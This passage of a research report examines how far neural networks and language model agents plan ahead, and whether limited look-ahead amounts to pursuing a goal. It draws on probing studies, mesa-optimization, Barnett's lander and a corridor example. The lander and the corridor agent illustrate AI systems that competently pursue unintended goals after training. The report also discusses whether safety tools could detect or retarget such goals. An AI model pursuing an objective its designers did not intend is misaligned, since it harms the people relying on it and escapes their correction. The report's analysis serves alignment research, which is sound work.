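In July 2026, Silva, Tu and Monperrus reported a far longer horizon in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*. They recorded hidden states from two open models as they worked on 1,231 programming tasks. A step is one model response together with its tool call, such as reading a file or running tests. Runs had a median of 52 steps and 36,000 tokens, so 25 steps cover many thousands of tokens.

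Linear probes predicted whether the program would pass all its tests a given number of steps later. The table shows approximate results for one model, Laguna-XS.2, on two sets of tasks. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random passing case above a random failing one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Steps ahead | SWE-Bench-Verified | SWE-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
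| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Silva and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the agents anticipate the programs they will write. But the probe predicts only whether a later program works, which it could do even if the hidden states contained no plan.

The program often stays the same for many steps. The median run contained only two edits, and the researchers carried each program's test result forward until the next edit. If the code fails now and the agent spends the next 25 steps reading files, a probe that detects the current failure will also be right about the result 25 steps later. This could explain much of the decline in the table, because a longer interval is more likely to contain an edit.

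A hidden state may also encode how difficult the task is. If the bug looks simple, the agent will probably succeed whichever edits it chooses. Difficulty changes little during a run, so it could produce the weak signal that persists out to 50 steps. The researchers tested the probes on tasks that were not in the probes' training data, so the probes could not have memorised those tasks, but they could still rely on general signs of difficulty.

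A plan would specify what the agent is going to do, such as which function it will change. Researchers could look for a plan by training a probe to predict the content of the next edit, then altering the activations to see whether the edit changes. The studies of the Sokoban network ran both tests on individual pushes. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their probes do not show that the agents use the information, and they leave causal tests to future work.

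### Plans that may change early

The measured horizon can also depend on how much the model has already written. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked two models for lists of 60 random guesses at people's heights and used the hidden states to predict later guesses. The predictions were much worse for guesses further ahead. But at a fixed distance of eight tokens, they improved as the list grew, until they explained nearly 80% of the variation for Llama-3.1-8B and almost all of it for Qwen-2.5-7B.

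Yan and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. For a prompt I and a possible response s,

P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) · P(s).

A prompt written by a person differs from the model's own text, so many responses seem to fit it, and the model's prior preferences, P(s), strongly influence which one it chooses. As the model adds its own text, the context becomes more familiar and fewer responses fit. A plan may therefore change early and then settle. If so, an early hidden state would predict later text poorly, even if it contained a plan at the time.

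A simpler explanation for the height guesses is that the lists may have been repetitive. The models always wrote their top-ranked token, which can cause repetition and make later entries easy to predict.

A second experiment tested whether early answers are biased. The models were given 64 numbers drawn at random around a hidden mean and had to continue the list. When the mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9. When it continued a list of 64 numbers it had generated itself, the first number averaged 9.4. But the bias clearly shrank for only three of the seven means tested in Llama, and the difference was never statistically significant in Qwen. These results give some support for an early bias that fades, though neither experiment showed one plan replacing another.

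### Training a model to look ahead

Language models can also be trained explicitly to look ahead. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, March 2026) introduced latent look-ahead, in which the model postpones choosing a token instead of choosing it after one forward pass.

1. It reads the puzzle and computes a hidden state for the next token.
2. It feeds this state back in as an additional input, without converting it into a token, and computes another state. It repeats this for a set number of steps.
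3. In a final pass, all these states can read one another, so the later ones can correct the earlier ones.
4. The model chooses the next token from the first state.

Training requires the first state to predict the next token, the second to predict the one after, and so on. In a Sudoku, for example, the first blank might allow 1 or 3. If a later blank that must differ from it can only be 3, the first has to be 1.

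The researchers trained two-layer transformers on four tasks. For comparison, they gave some models the same number of "pause" tokens, which allow extra computation but don't train look-ahead. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Task | Ordinary training | Pause tokens | Latent look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| Finding which node a graph connects to | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
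| Mazes | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

The gain on mazes is only about six of the 200 test mazes, but the gains on the other tasks are substantial. Adding layers did not have the same effect, since an ordinary transformer with 32 layers solved only 80% of the small Sudokus. Part of the gain came from the repeated computation itself. A version that fed its states back but trained only the last of them also beat ordinary training, though by less than the full method.

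The benefit mostly disappeared when Noci and colleagues added the method to existing language models. Results were mixed on mathematics and logic and did not improve on Sudoku. They suggest that these models may already have learned some look-ahead, and that the new behaviour is harder to teach after ordinary training.

### Reasoning written out in text

Latent look-ahead and written reasoning both avoid the limit of a single forward pass by adding more passes. A model that has written "three so far" can read those words in the next pass and add one, so it can solve a long Parity problem without working out more than one count in advance. The models that Xu and colleagues tested did little better than chance on Parity and Cycle questions when they had to answer without written reasoning.

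A model can therefore write out a long plan even if its hidden states reach only a short way ahead. It can write down several approaches, try one and return to another if the first fails, while each forward pass contributes only a small step. The two-token result is a limit on how much of the wording a probe could predict, and it gives little evidence about how far such a written plan can extend.

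Language models can answer some questions without writing out their reasoning. Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever the adapter predicted the answer with high confidence within the first five tokens. The model skipped it on 16.2% of common-sense questions and on none of the Parity problems, and its average accuracy across all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

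## Whether limited look-ahead amounts to pursuing a goal

Researchers disagree about whether a network that looks a few steps ahead, and relies on learned estimates beyond that, is pursuing a goal, partly because they define "pursuing a goal" differently. Some require a particular process inside the network, while others require only that its choices keep bringing about the same outcome when circumstances change. The same network can meet one definition but not the other.

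### Search against a represented objective

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's purpose, which is what its designer or training optimized it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for. Only an optimizer, which searches for options that score well on an objective it represents internally, has a goal in this sense.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" doesn't rely on behaviour alone to decide whether a system is an optimizer, because any behaviour fits some objective. For example, a bottle cap's objective could be 1 if the cap does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. The cap maximizes this objective perfectly, but the objective is useless for predicting what the cap will do. The paper distinguishes a system's behavioural objective, which its behaviour appears to optimize, from a mesa-optimizer's mesa-objective, which it uses in its search.

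The internal process matters most when conditions change. A system that computes its actions from an objective should keep pursuing that objective in unfamiliar situations, whereas rules fitted to old situations may stop working together. Hubinger and colleagues compare plants, which follow heuristics that evolution selected, with humans, who also search. Humans can therefore do things evolution never selected for, such as building computers.

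In a footnote, they say they assume search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. Networks with limited look-ahead are a good reason to doubt that search is sufficient. In an unfamiliar situation, such a network may still search, but its evaluator scores the end of each sequence it considers using what it learned in familiar ones.

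Researchers also disagree about what counts as search. In the discussion below the essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, its author calls a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, instead counts any process that accepts problems from a broad class and returns good solutions. The author objects that this would include Gauss-Jordan elimination, which solves a system of equations without trying candidates. A network that compares two or three moves hardly searches by the author's standard, but it might by Wentworth's if it can do this for many different goals.

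### Pursuing the wrong goal by switching between rules

A system can also do harm by competently pursuing the wrong outcome without any search. Barnett, in *Malign generalization without internal search*, imagines a lunar lander that training rewards for reaching a landing pad. The pad is always red in training, and the lander learns these rules:

| Position of the red ground | Left thruster | Right thruster |
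|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the lander will steer into the crater without ever comparing options or scoring an outcome. Barnett points out that the lander located the red ground correctly, so it did not mistake the crater for the pad. Its rules led it to a place its designers did not intend.

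Barnett argues that agents that work this way need not be very simple, because their rules could call on powerful subroutines, such as one that computes the fastest route to Paris. Some of these subroutines might search, but the agent could still go wrong because of the rules that choose between them.

In the comments, Hubinger describes such an agent as an optimizer whose objective is defined case by case. He thinks that researchers could read a fixed set of cases fairly easily, and that capabilities robust enough to be dangerous probably still require optimization. Barnett compares the agent to a person told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. Stating that rule would be simpler than inventing an objective that the person maximizes, though we could do either. Similarly, we could say that a calculator maximizes the probability of giving whatever answers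 its program produces.

The dispute matters in practice because a safety tool that looks for a search process and reads its objective would find nothing in the lander, although the lander reliably heads for red ground. Barnett's example therefore seems to refute the claim that competently pursuing a wrong outcome requires search, but it doesn't show that rules are as robust as search. A ridge in front of the red ground could stop a lander that follows these three rules, while one that worked out the consequences of its actions might fly around it.

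### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Demski argues that Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only one of two kinds of optimization. A selection process can try an option, learn how good it is and then try another, and only its final choice counts. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets one attempt. The missile follows a single path, and each correction affects which corrections are possible later.

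Control processes can be quite sophisticated without selecting between options. A plant achieves complicated goals in complicated environments, with no apparent target represented inside it. A guided missile might track its target with a simple world model and steer by a formula. It would then represent an objective but have no goal under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it doesn't search. Demski thinks systems start to resemble agents at some point before they use search.

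A chess program is a controller with a selection process inside it. Every move it plays counts, but it chooses each one by comparing many possibilities. The search also involves a kind of control, because each evaluation takes time and the program must choose well what to examine next. In AlphaZero, the learned policy helps make that choice.

We can judge such a system as a selector, by whether it finds options that its own model and evaluator rate highly, or as a controller, by whether it achieves its goal in the real environment. The maths searches that kept overrated partial solutions did better as selectors than as controllers.

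Control is a flawed test for goals because it depends partly on the observer. To say that a missile hit a small target, we need to specify where else it could have gone and what we count as success. Demski accepts this and says that there may be no single correct objective to measure a controller against.

Ngo, in *On Goal-Models* (2026), connects the distinction to how far away the goal is. A chief executive can steer a company by making constant corrections, but a student who wants to become a chief executive is too far from that goal to steer towards it and must first choose between plans. A commenter disagrees because the student will have only one career, and so only one attempt. The commenter gives an example closer to selection, in which a dancer performs half a dozen dances for a coach and lets the coach pick one.

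A network with a short look-ahead does almost the opposite of Ngo's example. It compares specific options for the next few steps and relies on its evaluator to guide it towards more distant goals. It can therefore fail when the goal is distant and the evaluator is inaccurate.

### A corridor where the goal moves

An example shows how look-ahead depth and evaluator generality interact. An agent starts at cell 5 of a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 10, and moves one cell left or right at each step. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward is worth 1 on the first step, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third.

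The goal was at cell 10 throughout training, so the evaluator learned

v(s) = 0.9^(9 − s)

for cells 0 to 9. We now move the goal to cell 2. The agent can recognise the goal if its look-ahead reaches it, but its evaluator has not changed. With a depth of 2, it compares four lines:

| Steps | Final cell | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 3 | 0.81 × 0.53 = 0.43 |
| Left, right | 5 | 0.81 × 0.66 = 0.53 |
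| Right, left | 5 | 0.81 × 0.66 = 0.53 |
| Right, right | 7 | 0.81 × 0.81 = 0.66 |

Two steps left would put the agent next to the new goal, but this sequence of moves gets the lowest value. The agent moves right and keeps heading for the old goal.

With a look-ahead depth of 3, the agent finds that moving three steps left earns the reward and is worth 0.81. Moving three steps right leads to cell 8 and is still worth 0.66, so the agent turns left.

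We could instead keep the look-ahead short and give the agent a more general evaluator that takes the goal's location, g, as an input:

v(s, g) = 0.9^(|s − g| − 1).

With a depth of 1, a step left is now worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and a step right is worth 0.9 × 0.73 = 0.66. The old evaluator gave the same values at a depth of 3, and the agent again turns left.

The table shows which starting cells from 0 to 9, excluding the goal itself, lead each agent to cell 2:

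| Evaluator | Depth | Successful starting cells |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for cell 10 | 1 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Trained for cell 10 | 2 | 0, 1, 3, 4 |
| Trained for cell 10 | 3 | 0, 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| Trained for cell 10 | 7 | All |
| Takes the goal as input | 1 | All |

From cells to the right of the goal, the agent with the old evaluator needs a search depth at least equal to its distance from the goal. No estimate is higher than 1, so a line that reaches no reward within h steps is worth at most 0.9^h, while one that reaches a reward within h steps is worth at least 0.9^(h − 1). The agent therefore always chooses a goal within its search depth over one that its evaluator only predicts.

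Depth and evaluator generality can thus partly substitute for each other. In a corridor, searching deeper takes little extra compute because there are few lines to check. In chess, the number of lines grows so quickly with depth that finding a distant goal by search soon takes too much compute. The h-step error bound gives no useful guarantee here either. The old evaluator's errors are so large that, at a depth of 3, the bound allows a loss of more than 8, while the whole reward is 1.

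Beyond the horizon, the evaluator determines which goal the agent heads for. With a depth of 3, the agent goes to cell 2 if it starts at cell 5, and towards cell 10 if it starts at cell 6. It uses the same procedure in both cases, so neither cell is its goal in every situation. The agent also reaches cell 2 from cells 0 and 1, even with a depth of 1, but this is misleading because it does so only on the way to cell 10.

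The agent also has to recognise the goal in its new location. If it still expects a reward at cell 10 and none at cell 2, searching deeper does not help. With a depth of 5, it finds the expected reward at cell 10, gives that path a value of 0.66 and goes right. The agent searches correctly but for the wrong goal, like an agent that has learned to seek red things instead of doors.

### Changing the goal of a hybrid

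If a network stored its goal in one place, researchers could in principle replace it. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposes finding the network's search process and its internal concept for a suitable target, such as what the user intends, then redirecting the search to that target. This would remove the mismatch between the objective that training rewarded and the one the network uses. Wentworth acknowledges that people would still need to choose a good target, and that the network might have no search process to redirect.

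Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the systems people care about will have such a process. Search takes much more computation than heuristics, so a network might consider only ten plans, or perhaps a million, out of a vast number. Its performance would then depend mostly on how it generates those plans, and changing how it scores them might have little effect.

To illustrate the objection with invented numbers, suppose that a network's heuristics developed for its old goal, and that each plan they propose has an independent 1% chance of being good for the new one. The chance that ten proposals include at least one good plan is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. The network needs 230 proposals to raise this to 90%. If its heuristics never propose a good plan, it will fail however well the new objective scores plans.

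Wentworth replies that a search can generate its own heuristics by relaxing the problem, which means solving an easier version with some constraints removed. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, a rough guide to any destination. Many other heuristics depend on the environment but not on the goal.

In the corridor, relaxation produces exactly the general evaluator that works at depth 1, because there are no walls to ignore. Relaxation is less reliable where obstacles matter. On Luštrek and Bulitko's game maps, estimates that ignored obstacles were often much too low and could mislead a deeper search.

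Shah then distinguishes two possible designs. In one, the whole network is a single search with one fixed objective. Training would probably fill it with heuristics specific to that objective, because they make the search more efficient. In the other, one part of the network selects subproblems and calls a search subroutine on them. Redirecting the subroutine would not change the part that selects subproblems.

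Wentworth expects something like the second design and would redirect only the outermost search, which would still set its own subproblems. Shah accepts that a trained network could work this way, but expects real systems to depend more on heuristics tuned to their training and less on search.

Another commenter gives the example of changing Stockfish's objective from winning to having as many pawns as possible. The basic search would still run, but Stockfish's methods for recognising a winning move and its tables of solved endgames would no longer help. The commenter thinks that finding equally good heuristics for the new objective would probably require a separate learning process.

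Someone replied to this comment that the most dangerous AI systems will be general, so their methods must work for many tasks. The Stockfish commenter answered that general systems can still be much better at some tasks than others. Humans, for instance, can aim to build large cubes of iron, but are much better at seeking status. A system redirected to a new goal might therefore pursue it and still lose to competitors that were trained for their own goals.

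Shah's objection seems stronger for the networks in this report, because most of them handle a narrow range of goals. Moving a maze's endpoints changes only the details of the one task the maze network learned. In the Sokoban network, editing the predicted target rarely changed the agent's behaviour as intended. Wentworth's proposal may work better for a system that already accepts many goals as inputs, since training would have favoured heuristics that are useful for all of them.

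Several parts of a hybrid network can contribute to pursuing a goal. One part may recognise success, another may estimate how close a state is to it, and others may propose actions or weigh the results. All of them affect what the system does. For example, Leela's late preference for safe moves can override a winning line that its look-ahead has found.

### Measuring goal-directedness by behaviour

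A goal may have no single location inside a network, so some researchers measure goal-directedness by behaviour and treat it as a matter of degree. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

Their measure compares two predictions of a system's actions. One assumes that the system picks each of its n available actions at random. The other assumes that it tends to choose actions with a higher expected utility, with a parameter β that sets how strongly it does so. For a single decision, the score is

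max over β of the average of [log p_β(a | s) − log(1/n)],

where p_β(a | s) is the predicted probability of the action a that the system takes in situation s.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and one side has cheese. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the average log probability is −0.50 for the best utility-based prediction and −0.69 for random choice. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. The measure does not require search, so Barnett's lander could score highly for seeking red ground.

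The score depends on where we observe the system, which MacDermott and colleagues list as a limitation. Suppose we score only the first step of the corridor agent with the old evaluator and a depth of 3, and count a step towards cell 2 as success. The agent gets the maximum score of 0.69 if we test it from cells 3, 4 and 5, but only about 0.01 if we test it from all nine starting cells in the table above, because it steps towards cell 2 from only five of them.

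The score also depends on which goal researchers test. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly those actions. Researchers may miss a goal they did not think to test. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that studying a network's internals could eventually help with both problems.

A low score can also mean that a system lacks the ability to reach a goal. To separate ability from goal-directedness, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Their score is

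(R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀),

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of random actions and R_c is the result the model would get by making full use of its abilities.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16.5 cm, and its measuring skill, tested separately, would be enough for 17 cm. The model's score is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

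Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025 and found that most did not make full use of their abilities, often because they took too few measurements. Prompts that encouraged them to try harder helped only somewhat. The scores are too old to describe current models, but they show that a model can have a skill without fully applying it to its goal.

This separation is harder to make for a hybrid network, because its evaluator provides both skill and direction. Suppose the corridor agent with a depth of 2 starts at cell 5. It gets a full score if we treat its old evaluator as a limit on its ability, because it is then doing the best it can. It gets a low score if we count only its ability to walk three cells and recognise the goal. We can't tell from the formula which score is correct.

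Other tests sort systems into levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme by Chiappetta and Mahari that draws on American case law and philosophy to assess, among other things, how stable a system's purpose is. At level 0, a system represents no goal and only reacts. At level 1, it can restate a goal but is easily redirected, and at level 2, it keeps to a goal within a single context or over a short horizon. Barnett's lander doesn't fit this scale well, because it represents no goal and only reacts but would be hard to redirect away from red ground.

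Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They argue that the same behavior can fit goals described at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs to some cheese might be seeking that particular piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. They also argue that the calculations become intractable when several agents respond to each other. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

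Even in the corridor, the agent's goal can be described in several ways. During training, the agent could have been learning to reach cell 10, to reach the last cell or to keep going right. Moving the goal or lengthening the corridor would distinguish some of these possibilities, but no finite set of tests can rule out every alternative. This is a good argument against using a single number to measure how goal-directed a system is. It is a weaker argument against a comparison that specifies the goal and the range of situations, because that comparison can still help predict what a system will do within that range.

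### Comparing actions with a decoded map

An agent can also fail because its internal representation of the environment is wrong. Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested for this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026) by comparing a model's actions with a map they decoded from its activations. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, as it moved towards a goal in grids of 7×7 to 15×15 squares. The model was given the whole grid as text and wrote out its reasoning before each move.

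The model made optimal moves less often on larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests the model was responding to the task itself rather than just favouring certain layouts.

The model was less robust to a distracting object. When it needed a key to open a door, it always collected the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association, a heuristic from training, competes with the goal in the prompt.

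To decode the map, the researchers trained a probe on activations from before the model began reasoning. The probe predicted whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space, with about 70% accuracy. It placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but often missed walls. A linear probe was 39% accurate on grids where the more complex probe reached 76%.

Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

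This is a useful way to separate the two, but the evidence for that conclusion is limited. The model's moves fit the real grid slightly better than the decoded one, at about 87% across grid sizes. There are only four possible moves, and often more than one is optimal, so some wrong moves will fit an inaccurate map by chance. A good comparison would be how often the wrong moves fit a map decoded from a different attempt. With several possible positions allowed for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps fitted more of the moves than the real grid did. But allowing more positions also makes more moves count as optimal, which could produce much of this improvement.

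The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. Using activations from before the reasoning, the decoder predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time and the first five moves 7.3% of the time. Using activations from after the reasoning, it predicted the first move correctly 66.5% of the time but was worse at predicting sequences of five or more moves. The activations may therefore shift from encoding a rough route towards encoding the next move as the model reasons.

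Guessing each move at random would get five in a row right only 0.1% of the time, but a decoder that used only the rough direction of the goal would also beat this baseline, because routes often continue in the same direction.

No experiment has clearly shown that the map or the plan affects the model's moves. In preliminary experiments, Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the move. Replacing them in a single layer at the tokens where the probe read the map had no effect. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens is much like giving the model a different grid, so it does not show that the model uses the decoded map.

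A stronger test would move only the goal in the model's internal map and leave the text of the grid unchanged. If the model then walked to the new location from many starting points, including distant ones, this would be good evidence that the map directs its choices. It would also be a small version of the retargeting that Wentworth proposes.
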